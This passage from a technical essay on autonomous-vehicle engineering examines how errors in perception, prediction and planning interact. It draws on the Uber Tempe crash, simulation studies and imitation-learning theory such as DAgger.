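At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system recognised an emergency. By design, it then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. The car covered about 19 metres during the delay.

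When the second ended, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake at full force when that would only soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Some of these failures occurred within a single part. Perception never labelled her a pedestrian. Prediction assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the design did not account for people crossing there. Prediction could still project a pedestrian's path across the road from their observed movement, but only if perception kept the same label for long enough.

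The system lost her earlier positions because of how perception and prediction worked together. A changing label does much less harm if prediction keeps the earlier positions, and discarding them after a change does little harm if labels rarely change. Testing perception alone would have revealed some wrong labels but not their effect on prediction, while testing prediction on stable, hand-corrected labels would never have triggered the rule that discards positions.

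Better reporting of uncertainty would have solved only part of this problem. If perception had passed on a probability for each label, the switches between "vehicle" and "other" might have become small changes in those probabilities. But the possibilities would still have been a parked object, a car in the left lane and a bicycle in the left lane, and weighting them differently would not have added a person walking across the road.

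The one-second wait also arose from how the parts were combined. Uber told investigators it feared that the system would detect hazards that did not exist and brake violently. The wait guarded against these false alarms but also delayed the response to real hazards. Removing it would not have been enough, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. At that limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking the system could use, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

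Another layer of protection, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, switched off whenever Uber's system drove. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from both. Volvo later simulated its braking system in 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

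Uber's later changes addressed most of these faults. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, removed the one-second wait and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber replayed the sensor data through its new software, the system labelled the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself. The new software also included other changes, so the result does not show how much each repair contributed.

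The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than any of these technical faults. She failed to monitor them because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and kept looking down for 5 seconds. The NTSB listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with their growing complacency. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

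It reasoned that an experimental system will have faults, so the danger depends on what the company does to contain them. Either a better link between perception and prediction or an attentive operator might have prevented this crash.

### Forecasting from real perception

Researchers have often trained and tested forecasting models on tracks corrected by hand. Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, started from raw lidar data instead. Their network first detects where objects will be in the future and then works backwards to where each one is now. It can link several future positions to one present object, so it can represent a driver who might turn or go straight. Peri and colleagues report that it was more accurate overall than the modular and end-to-end systems they compared it with.

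Peri and colleagues also found that the usual forecasting scores become unreliable when the system has to detect the objects itself. They could build simple systems that exploited the scores. For example, if a score averages the forecast error over detected objects, a system that misses an erratic cyclist and detects only parked cars will have a very low average error. Peri and colleagues therefore proposed scores that measure detection and forecasting together.

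In 2023, Yihong Xu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving forecasting models the output of real perception systems instead of hand-corrected tracks. Accuracy fell substantially. Imprecise positions were only part of the reason, because the flaws in real perception output also differ in kind from those in the corrected data. Training the models further on real perception output did not easily close the gap.

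This is the distribution shift assumed in the merge example, now measured on real systems, and it supports the idea of a combination effect. But the experiments measured forecast errors, and many forecast errors don't change what the car does. Two years later, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) still called for a benchmark that tests forecasting under realistic conditions and accounts for tracking and detection errors.

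### Which errors matter to the planner

Standard detection scores count how many real objects a system detects and how many it reports that aren't there. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that these scores penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. A detector can therefore improve its score by finding more of the distant parked cars while still missing the few objects that matter for safety.

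Even a correct detection can come too late. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, with a one-second reaction time, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. A car that recognises a stop sign at 40 metres can therefore stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one, even though its detection score is the same in both cases.

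In 2020 Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed judging perception by its effect on a planner. They ran a learned planner twice on the same scene, first with the true objects and then with the detected ones, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the car's future positions. If the detector misses another car but the planned movement barely changes, the error has little effect on the score. The score therefore depends on the planner, and if the planner gives too little weight to cyclists, the score will give too little weight to errors in detecting them.

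Kaul and colleagues avoid the need for a planner by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. A car approaching a stationary object at speed v from a distance R, with a reaction time of t, needs to brake at v² ÷ 2(R − vt). At 14 metres per second, with their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car needs to brake at 2.1 metres per second squared if the system detects a stopped car 50 metres ahead. If the system doesn't detect that car until it is 20 metres away, the required braking rises to 6.2 metres per second squared, which they class as emergency braking.

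The score for a missed object is the hardest braking needed at any point during the miss. The score for a phantom, an object that does not exist, is the average braking needed multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. In one recording, a tracker reported a phantom car some 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The phantom never required hard braking, but the total came to 7.2 metres per second, or about 26 kilometres per hour of lost speed. A third score measures how sharply the car would have to swerve.

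They applied the scores to three perception systems on two public sets of recorded drives. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. On one set, a system called AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than one called CenterPoint (about 36,000 compared with about 40,000), but its phantoms would have caused about 50 per cent more needless braking in total. On the other set, the system with fewer phantoms would also have caused less needless braking.

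The third system, BEVFusion, combined lidar with cameras and had by far the fewest phantoms on both sets. But on the first set it also missed the most cars, and those misses required more braking in total than the other systems' misses did, a tradeoff that a single accuracy figure would not show.

These scores are still rough. The calculation ignores lanes, so it can count an oncoming car on the other side of the road as a threat. About 90 per cent of the missed cars that it rated critical on the first set were outside the car's path. The worst phantom scored a speed loss of 200 metres per second, which is impossible for a car. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find recordings to examine more closely, and say the scores cannot replace closed-loop tests.

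### Injecting errors on purpose

A closed-loop test can show which errors cause crashes if engineers add the errors themselves. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, using 18,356 simulated runs. A driverless car had to cross a street through gaps between five other cars that had right of way. In about half of the runs, a program altered the list of objects passing from perception to the planner. It removed a car, added one, hid part of the view, shifted positions or delayed the information.

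Without these errors, the car crashed in about 1 per cent of runs. The errors multiplied the odds of a collision (the chance of a collision divided by the chance of none) by 3.09. Missed cars multiplied the odds by 5.20, a blind area by 4.92 and phantom cars by 2.23.

The effect of an error depended heavily on the scene. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, but the same rotation to the left did not raise the odds significantly. Errors that removed or duplicated the third car in the queue lowered the odds to about a quarter of their normal level. Nascimento and colleagues think the layout of the intersection and the timing of the traffic explain these differences. The multipliers come from one crossing and one deliberately simple planner, and would be different on other roads.

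In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested a fault much like the one in Tempe. They simulated a car following another on a highway and made the leading car vanish from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the braking system treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The cars collided in 27.3 per cent of these highway runs, and in none of the runs without the injected error.

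Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports emergency braking in 6.1 per cent of normal runs, yet the brakes were set to act when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and the lowest time in any normal run was 1.6 seconds. The study is better evidence that losing an object's history can cause a crash than of how often this happens.

### What frequent replanning absorbs

A robot carries out only the beginning of each plan before it makes another, which keeps many errors from doing harm. The speed error of 0.5 metres per second makes the forecast wrong by 2 metres after 4 seconds, but by only 5 centimetres after a tenth of a second. If the car replans ten times a second and the next speed estimate is correct, it discards the bad forecast almost at once. A phantom that lasts a tenth of a second and makes the car brake at 3 metres per second squared slows it by 0.3 metres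 per second. Open-loop tests can therefore make perception errors look more dangerous than they are.

The simulated crossing gives this argument some support. The planner received new information about 70 times a second. A delay of 0.29 seconds did not significantly raise the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them. Errors that came and went multiplied the odds by 2.34, while errors that lasted for the whole run once they occurred multiplied them by 3.86.

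Nascimento and colleagues also found no significant rise when the probability of an error was only 1 or 5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it seems. For the lasting errors, the program decided once, at the start of each run, whether the run would contain an error. At a probability of 1 per cent, about 99 of every 100 such runs therefore had no error for replanning to compensate for.

The same detail casts doubt on another of their results. They report that the car passed closer to other traffic even when errors were rare, which would mean that replanning prevented collisions but still reduced the safety margin. In the runs testing lasting errors, the closest distance fell by an average of 1.73 metres, but on average only 18 per cent of those runs can have contained an error. For errors alone to produce that average, the distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by about 9.5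 metres, which is more than the normal distance of 8.6 metres. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must have contributed.

Replanning works when errors are brief and the next observation is likely to be right, but perception errors often last much longer. In the recordings that Kaul and colleagues studied, BEVFusion, the system with the fewest phantom detections, missed a car directly ahead for about 16 seconds. A planner could have made 160 new plans in that time, none of which would have accounted for the car. Uber's system in Tempe also kept updating its forecasts until the crash, but it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

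Brief errors can do harm too if the car reacts to them strongly. In highway simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, phantoms set off emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of runs, and in most of these the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. They propose that the car brake hard only after an obstacle has persisted for a short time. That filters out brief phantoms, but when the obstacle is real, a car travelling at 20 metres per second loses 2 metres of stopping distance for every tenth of a second it waits.

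## What happens to the whole when one part improves

Many perception errors don't affect what a car does, so a company can raise its perception score without making the car safer. Improving perception can even make the car worse if the other parts depend on the old errors. To find out how much an improvement to one part helps, engineers have to test the whole car with only that part changed.

### Measuring the combination effect

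In a perfect-information substitution, an engineer replaces one part's output with the true answer and measures the effect on the whole. Repeating this for every combination of parts lets the engineer measure the combination effect, the extra failures caused by joining the parts.

In the on-ramp merge, perception, prediction and planning can each be real or perfect, which gives eight versions of the car. Suppose each version makes 10,000 simulated merges, with these results (all the numbers are invented):

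| Real parts (the rest are perfect) | Collisions |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| perception | 3 |
| prediction | 6 |
| planning | 4 |
| perception and prediction | 22 |
| perception and planning | 8 |
| prediction and planning | 10 |
| all three | 31 |

The car with three perfect parts still crashes once, perhaps because another driver runs into it. Replacing only its perception with the real version adds 2 collisions, replacing only prediction adds 5, and replacing only planning adds 3. These separate effects sum to 10, but replacing all three parts adds 30 collisions, so the combination effect is 20.

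The rows with two real parts help locate the excess collisions. Perception and prediction together add 21 collisions, 14 more than the 7 they add separately. The other two pairs have excesses of 2 and 1, and the remaining 3 excess collisions appear only when all three parts are real. An engineer with these results would start with the link between perception and prediction.

Starting from the real car and perfecting one part at a time gives different results. Perfect perception removes 21 of the 31 collisions, perfect prediction removes 23 and perfect planning removes 9. These add up to 53, although only 30 collisions can be removed, because a collision that needs errors in both perception and prediction disappears when either part becomes perfect, so it counts twice. Someone who tried only perfect perception might blame perception for 21 collisions, but its errors cause just 2 when the other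 parts are perfect.

If the car with three real parts had only 6 more collisions than the perfect one, the effect would be −4, because the parts would offset some of one another's errors.

Collisions are rare, so chance affects all these counts. If the eight sets of merges were independent, chance would typically shift the calculated effect by about 7 collisions, so an effect of 20 would stand out but one of 5 would not. Using the same traffic scenes for every version reduces this variation.

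### What counts as the true answer

The example assumes that someone can supply a perfect version of every part. This is realistic for perception, at least in a simulator, which stores the position and speed of every object. An engineer can use those values instead of the perception network's estimates.

A recording of what other drivers did next gives the right answer for prediction only while the robot acts as the recorded car did. If the recorded car merged but the planner under test waits on the ramp, the driver behind has no reason to slow down as they did in the recording, so a forecast that matches the recording is wrong.

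In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives, and making the other traffic follow the recording whatever the robot did. They paired several prediction models with two planners. One predictor replayed the recorded future, so its forecasts were always right. Because no simulated driver reacts to the robot, the experiment can't show whether better forecasts help a car negotiate a merge.

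Even in this simpler setting, higher accuracy on recorded data did not always produce better driving. In some cases the car drove as well or better using a model with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Researchers meanwhile compete over tiny gains in accuracy. The top 100 entries on one public leaderboard differ by less than 15 centimetres in forecast error.

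Bouzidi and colleagues found that it also matters whether forecasts stay consistent from one moment to the next. Public prediction contests don't test this, because they require only one forecast per scene. The planner matters too, since one of the two planners used only the most likely path for each driver and so couldn't benefit from better forecasts of the less likely ones. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, benchmarks generally don't account for how a planner will use the forecasts.

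Interaction planning has no true answer to substitute for the planner's output. The best action depends on how the driver behind would respond to each thing the car might do, and a recording shows only the response to what the car did. In a simulator, an engineer can search for an action that would have avoided a collision, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. People also disagree about how long a car should wait to avoid a small risk. So the rows with perfect planning need a stand-in, such as a much slower and stronger planner.

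Engineers can go through the logs of each crash and check which parts made errors. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *MoDitector* for Pylot, a modular driving system, in the driving simulator CARLA. They used two existing programs that search for dangerous traffic scenes. One found 98 failures, 47 of which the team could not attribute to an error in exactly one part. The other found 265 failures, and the same was true of 190 of them.

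These numbers don't measure the effect of combining the parts. If perception and planning both made errors before a crash, the planning error alone might have been enough to cause it. The count also depends on how large a deviation must be to be classed as an error. Wang and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of forecast errors of 0.1 metres could cause a failure, compared with 45 per cent of errors of 1 metre.

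### Self-defeating improvements

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether improving one learned model can make a system worse. They studied upstream models, whose output feeds one or more downstream models. They call a change a self-defeating improvement if it lowers the upstream model's test error but raises the error of at least one downstream model, even after engineers retrain the downstream models on the new output.

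This definition is demanding because it includes retraining. A downstream model adapted to the old output may well do worse on new output at first, but retraining should fix this. To explain why it may not, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into three terms.

Let T be the error of the downstream model as trained, and B the error of the best possible system. Let U be the error of the best downstream model that anyone could build on this upstream output. Let F be the error of the best one within the family that the designers chose, such as classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line. Then:

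T − B = (U − B) + (F − U) + (T − F)

If the downstream model gets worse, at least one of the three terms must have grown.

- U − B is the upstream error. It grows when the new output lacks something the downstream model needs. For example, a model that gets better at separating cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs in nearly the same way, which harms a downstream model that has to identify breeds.
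- F − U is the downstream approximation error. It grows when the designers' chosen family can't make use of the new output. The more accurate output may need a curved boundary between the classes, while a straight line was good enough for the old one.
- T − F is the downstream estimation error. It grows when the new output takes more training data to learn from. In one illustration by Wu and colleagues, six examples are enough to find a good boundary with the old output but too few with the new.

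Improving one model can also make the whole system worse when two upstream models feed the same downstream model. Suppose a camera model misidentifies 5 per cent of objects and a lidar model misidentifies 2 per cent, but they rarely get the same object wrong (these figures are invented). A new camera model misidentifies only 2 per cent, the same objects that the lidar model gets wrong. Although the camera model has improved, the downstream model can no longer use either model to correct the other's errors. Wu and colleagues call the resulting loss upstream compatibility error.

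They also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. An upstream network estimates this difference, called disparity, for every pixel. A fixed formula converts the disparities into distances, which are used to form a cloud of points like the output of a lidar. Downstream networks then detect cars and pedestrians in the cloud.

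The team trained two versions of the upstream network, the original to minimise the error in distance and the new one to minimise the error in disparity. The test measured disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21, so the new version counted as an improvement.

They then trained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each version's output and on perfect disparities. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

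| Objects and detector | Original disparity | Improved disparity | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors got slightly worse. For pedestrians, Point-RCNN lost almost 7 points while Frustum PointNet stayed about the same. (On a second score, which compares only the objects' outlines from above, Frustum PointNet's result for pedestrians did fall, from 50.49 to 48.29.)

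The likely cause for cars is that distance equals a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error produces a larger distance error for objects farther away. With an illustrative constant of 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 and a car 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. Underestimating disparity by 1 places the near car about 0.3 metres too far away and the distant car 4.4 metres too far. Training on distance error therefore penalises disparity mistakes more heavily for distant objects, and training on disparity error removes that extra penalty. In the new version, disparity error fell from 1.32 to about 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Most cars in the data were fairly far away, so the upstream error grew and the car detectors received worse information.

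The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new version was more accurate. Wu and colleagues point out that the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier, and this probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the new disparities than with the old ones. Point-RCNN scored 34.20 instead of 30.53, and Frustum PointNet scored 46.14 instead of 44.10. However, Point-RCNN's 34.20 was still no better than the 34.42 it scored before either change.

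The experiment shows that a better part can harm the parts after it even when engineers retrain them, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. The car scores fell by only about 1 point, and the comparison has no margins of error, so chance differences in training may account for some of the drop. The new version was also better only on the team's chosen score, and it might well have been worse on distance error. Perfect disparities raised every score by at least 19 points, so a large enough improvement would have helped all four detectors. These were open-loop tests of detectors, with no planner, so they can't show whether a car would have crashed more often.

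### Correcting a captioning system by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) came closer to the eight-version experiment in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, although their system captioned photographs rather than controlling a robot. They had no record of the correct output for each step of captioning, so they paid people online to correct each part's output and then ran the rest of the system on the corrections.

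The system had three learned parts. A visual detector picked words from a vocabulary of 1,000 to describe what was in the photograph. A language model, which had no access to the photograph, used those words to write 500 possible captions. A ranker then compared the captions with the photograph and chose one.

People judged 57.8 per cent of the captions for 1,000 photographs satisfactory. Correcting the visual detector alone raised this to 68.0 per cent, the language model alone to 59.3 per cent and the ranker alone to 73.6 per cent. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9 per cent.

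Fixing the parts together produced a gain of 29.1 percentage points, little more than the 27.5 points that the separate gains add up to. The difference is about 16 captions in 1,000, which could easily be chance. However, it could also be small because larger effects cancelled out. Some captions may have needed two corrections at once, while others would have become satisfactory after either one.

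Individual captions showed that the parts affected one another. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the visual detector wrongly listed a computer. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model rated a bear wearing glasses as unlikely and added a person to wear them. Correcting only the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent.

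The ranker was the most useful part to improve, although the system's designers had expected it to be the visual detector. The possible gain from improving the ranker was also limited, because for 19.2 per cent of the photographs most of the people checking found no good caption among its top ten. With every part corrected, 13.1 per cent of the captions were still unsatisfactory. Some of these failures came from the design itself. For example, the vocabulary lacked the word "guitar", so no correction could get it into a caption. Such failures correspond to the row with no real parts in the merge example.

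The full set of corrections cost $1,850, far less than building three better models to see what would happen. The method would be harder to use on a robot, because people would have to correct each part's output many times a second, and each correction would change what happened next.

### Parts without specifications

Software engineers normally expect that fixing a part will not damage the whole. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that this expectation does not hold for learned parts because they have no specifications in the usual sense.

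They compare the captioning system with a tax program in which one part calculates income, another calculates deductions and a third writes the tax return. Each part's output is either right or wrong for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault lies with the part that calculated income. Fixing that part can reveal mistakes that already existed in the other parts.

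Nobody can assign blame this way for the system's caption about a blender sitting on a cake. The photograph contained no blender, but the visual detector had listed one with a fairly low score of 0.57. The language model wrote an implausible sentence, although it used only the words it received, and the ranker chose that sentence despite the low score. All three parts did somewhat badly, but there was no rule for any of them to break. Developers expect a learned model to be wrong some of the time and judge it by its average accuracy on examples.

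Average accuracy is a poor substitute for a specification, because the average can improve while the errors move to the places where another part is most sensitive to them. If the specification for the stereo system had required distances correct to within 2 metres for everything up to 40 metres away, engineers could have checked whether the new disparity network still met it.

The perception contracts described earlier are specifications of this kind. But a contract makes it safe to swap one perception network for another only if later parts rely on nothing beyond the contract. A hand-written braking rule can meet that condition, but a learned planner may not, because training can make it depend on any regular pattern in its input. Kästner and colleagues point out that some models may learn to compensate for the common mistakes of the models before them.

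The problem does not seem unique to machine learning. Telephone engineers ran into it decades ago, when they developed call forwarding and call waiting separately and found that both features tried to handle the same call on a busy line. In a house, a heater, a fan and an automatic window can each work as designed and still interfere with one another through the air in the room, which no specification of the heater alone would reveal.

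They advise engineers to keep dividing systems into parts but to expect unplanned interactions. Engineers should test the whole as well as the parts, and decide in advance what happens when parts disagree. For example, if cruise control, emergency braking and the map produce different speeds, the car can always take the lowest. That is a sensible default, though the lowest speed is not always the safest when merging.

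### Planners given the true scene

Better perception can still help. In simulated driving, a planner given the true scene often does far better than one that relies on sensors.

*Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) contains a well-known early comparison of driving with and without exact information about the scene. The researchers first trained a "privileged" agent in the CARLA simulator, giving it a map with the exact positions of lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. They then trained a second agent, which had only a camera, to imitate the first. They aimed to produce a good camera-based driver, but their results also show how much the exact scene information helped.

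In a town where neither agent had trained, but in familiar weather, the privileged agent had little advantage over the camera agent. With regular traffic, the camera agent completed 94 per cent of the routes and the privileged agent 95 per cent. In unfamiliar weather, the camera agent completed only 70 per cent of the routes on empty streets, while the privileged agent completed all of them. Both agents did much worse in dense traffic. In familiar weather, the camera agent completed 51 per cent of those routes and the privileged agent 46 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs.

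Perfect perception would therefore have solved the weather problem but done little to solve the traffic problem. The simulator's autopilot, which had access to internal data about the simulated world, also completed only about 60 per cent of the routes in dense traffic. Some of these routes may have been nearly impossible within the time limit, so we can't tell from this result exactly how much of the problem was due to poor planning.

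Recent learned drivers are much better, but how far they trail a program that receives the true scene depends heavily on the test. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) compared learned drivers with PDM-Lite, a hand-written program of this kind. The driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. On routes of about 150 metres, the paper's best learned driver scored 95.2 and PDM-Lite scored 97.0. On routes of about 2 kilometres, the scores were 62 and 73. On routes averaging 12 kilometres, in a town where the learned driver had not trained, they were 3.5 and 36.3. Longer routes tend to lower any driver's score because the penalties multiply, but the learned driver's score fell much more.

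Nguyen and colleagues found that much of the gap came from how the learned driver was trained, not just from imperfect perception. Such drivers learn by copying an expert program, which may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The learner's camera images don't show the pedestrian, so it can't copy the braking reliably. The expert also passes close to other cars because it has their exact speeds, and the learner copies these small margins with only rough estimates of speed.

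The team restricted the expert to objects that the learner's sensors could pick up and made it drive more cautiously in poor visibility. The expert's score stayed about the same, but the learner's score on the 2-kilometre routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1 with the same network and amount of training data. Giving the learner clearer information about its route raised its score to 42.1. The rest of the rise to 62 came with more data, different sensors and other changes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to imitation itself, because small errors accumulate and the learner never practises recovering from them.

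The gap between a driver and the expert it learned from can vary widely, even when the expert is the same. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a driver that learned from PDM-Lite and scored 86.97 on the 150-metre routes, 10 points below the expert. It completed 71.97 per cent of them successfully, compared with the expert's 92.27 per cent. Each route contains a single dangerous situation, so the routes test little long-term planning. Because the gap was 2 points in one case and 10 in another, with the same expert and the same routes, its size can't be used to measure how hard perception is.

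A cleaner experiment keeps the planner and replaces its true inputs one at a time. Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023), in *Privileged to Predicted*, did this in CARLA with an agent that had learned to drive by trial and error from a true overhead map. With all true inputs, it scored 0.778 out of 1. When a network estimated the roads and lane markings, it scored 0.729, a drop well within the variation between runs. The agent could drive even when these estimates were very poor, because it mostly followed a separate layer that marked the desired route. When that route was estimated instead and the agent was retrained, the score fell to 0.484 in a single run. Estimating when to stop for red lights, again with retraining, gave 0.659.

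If these three losses added up, an agent that relied on all three estimates would score about 0.32. A lower score would suggest that combining the estimates causes further loss. Özsüer and colleagues did not test such an agent. They also used the true positions of vehicles and pedestrians throughout, after their network had almost entirely failed to locate pedestrians. The experiment therefore shows which inputs this planner depended on, but it does not measure the effect of combining the estimates.

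In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues joined two separately trained networks. One drew an overhead map from camera images, and the other planned from the map. The maps were quite good when tested on recorded drives, and a planner given true maps could drive almost perfectly. But together, the two networks completed only 30 to 39 per cent of the routes, depending on the town and the weather. The camera agent from the main experiment, which had learned to plan from images without drawing a map, completed all of them.

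When the car strayed slightly from the paths in the training data, the camera's view became a little unfamiliar, the map network drew a wrong map, and the planner failed. Chen and colleagues collected new training data in which they sometimes pushed the car off course, and the success rate rose to between 58 and 65 per cent. The map network had performed well on drives where an expert kept the car on course, but in the combined system its own errors affected where the car went and what the camera recorded next.

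## How the robot's own actions change what its parts see

The problem that spoiled the map network's drives can occur in a robot with only one learned part. Suppose a single network steers a car from camera images, and engineers trained it on recordings of a driver who stays within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre. A slightly wrong command puts the car 30 centimetres to one side. The recordings contain few images from there, so the next command is likely to be a little worse and to take the car somewhere the recordings don't cover at all. Engineers call this compounding error, and if the error grows by 10 per cent with each command, 1 centimetre becomes about 1.2 metres after 50 commands, or five seconds at ten commands a second. (These figures are illustrative.)

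### How mistakes add up over a drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much compounding error can worsen performance. In imitation learning, a program copies an expert's recorded actions to learn a policy, which is a rule that turns each observation into an action.

Say the task takes T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the expert gets into, the copy picks a different action with probability ε. Until its first mistake, the copy stays in those situations, so the chance of a mistake at each step is about ε. After that, nothing is known about how it will behave, so the calculation assumes that every remaining step costs 1. A mistake at the first step then spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most:

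ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

If the mistakes cluster at the start of the task, the total can reach εT², which is the limit that Ross and Bagnell proved.

At ten commands a second, a ten-second drive has 100 steps. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, we would expect 0.1 bad steps if mistakes had no after-effects, but the formula gives about 5. For a twenty-second drive, the figure without after-effects doubles to 0.2, while the formula's result quadruples to about 20.

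This rate of growth is a worst case. Drifting 5 centimetres does little harm if the car steers back. But in some tasks errors do add up this fast, so an engineer who has only the error rate on recorded drives can't guarantee slower growth.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert drives first, and engineers train a policy on the recording. Then that policy drives, and the expert marks the right action for each situation the policy reached. Engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. They keep the policy that did best in validation.

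ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations it gets into itself. Suppose that one wrong action, followed by expert control, adds at most u more to the total penalty than the right action would have. Now consider a series of drives, each T steps long. The expert controls all of the first drive, the learner takes the first step of the second, the first two steps of the third, and so on until it controls all T. Each extra step by the learner adds at most u, and only if its action differs from the expert's, which happens with average probability ε. The total extra penalty is therefore at most uTε.

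If the expert needs five steps to recover from any mistake, u is 5. With the same error rate of 0.001, the limit is 0.5 for the ten-second drive and 1 for the twenty-second drive, so it grows only in proportion to the drive's length.

The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, u is as large as the number of steps remaining, and the limit returns to the order of εT². The error rate may also be higher than before, because one policy now has to handle both ordinary and awkward situations. The learner also has to drive before it can drive well, which is easier to allow in a game than on a road.

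Ross and colleagues trained a learner to steer a kart in a video game, around a track floating in space. When it trained only on a person's laps, it kept falling off however many laps they added, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, it never fell. In a Super Mario game, a learner trained only on an expert program's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert program always jumped from farther back, so its recordings never showed how to get away from an obstacle directly in front.

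*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that training on recordings alone can sometimes give a cost that grows only in proportion to T, the length of the run. The paper bounds the chance that the copy departs from the expert at any point in a run. Under certain conditions, this bound halves when the number of demonstrations doubles, and it does not depend on T. Since a departure can cost at most T, the expected cost is at most T times that chance. The conditions include an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a family of policies that contains the expert's own, and training with the logarithmic loss.

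That argument works for choices such as which button to press, where a copy can match the expert exactly. A steering angle can take any value, so a copy is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some such tasks the error of any smooth, deterministic copy grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the machine would settle down on its own after a disturbance. The proof uses two machines that need different corrections, and too few demonstrations to tell which machine the copy is controlling. Any copy that imitates the expert well on the demonstrations then destabilises one of the two machines.

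They also found that it helps to use demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations and to carry out several actions in a row before using a new observation. In their simulation of a deliberately difficult system, committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the error. This complicates the case for frequent replanning, which discards brief perception errors but also gives a learned policy more chances to react to its own mistakes.

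### Copying an effect instead of a cause

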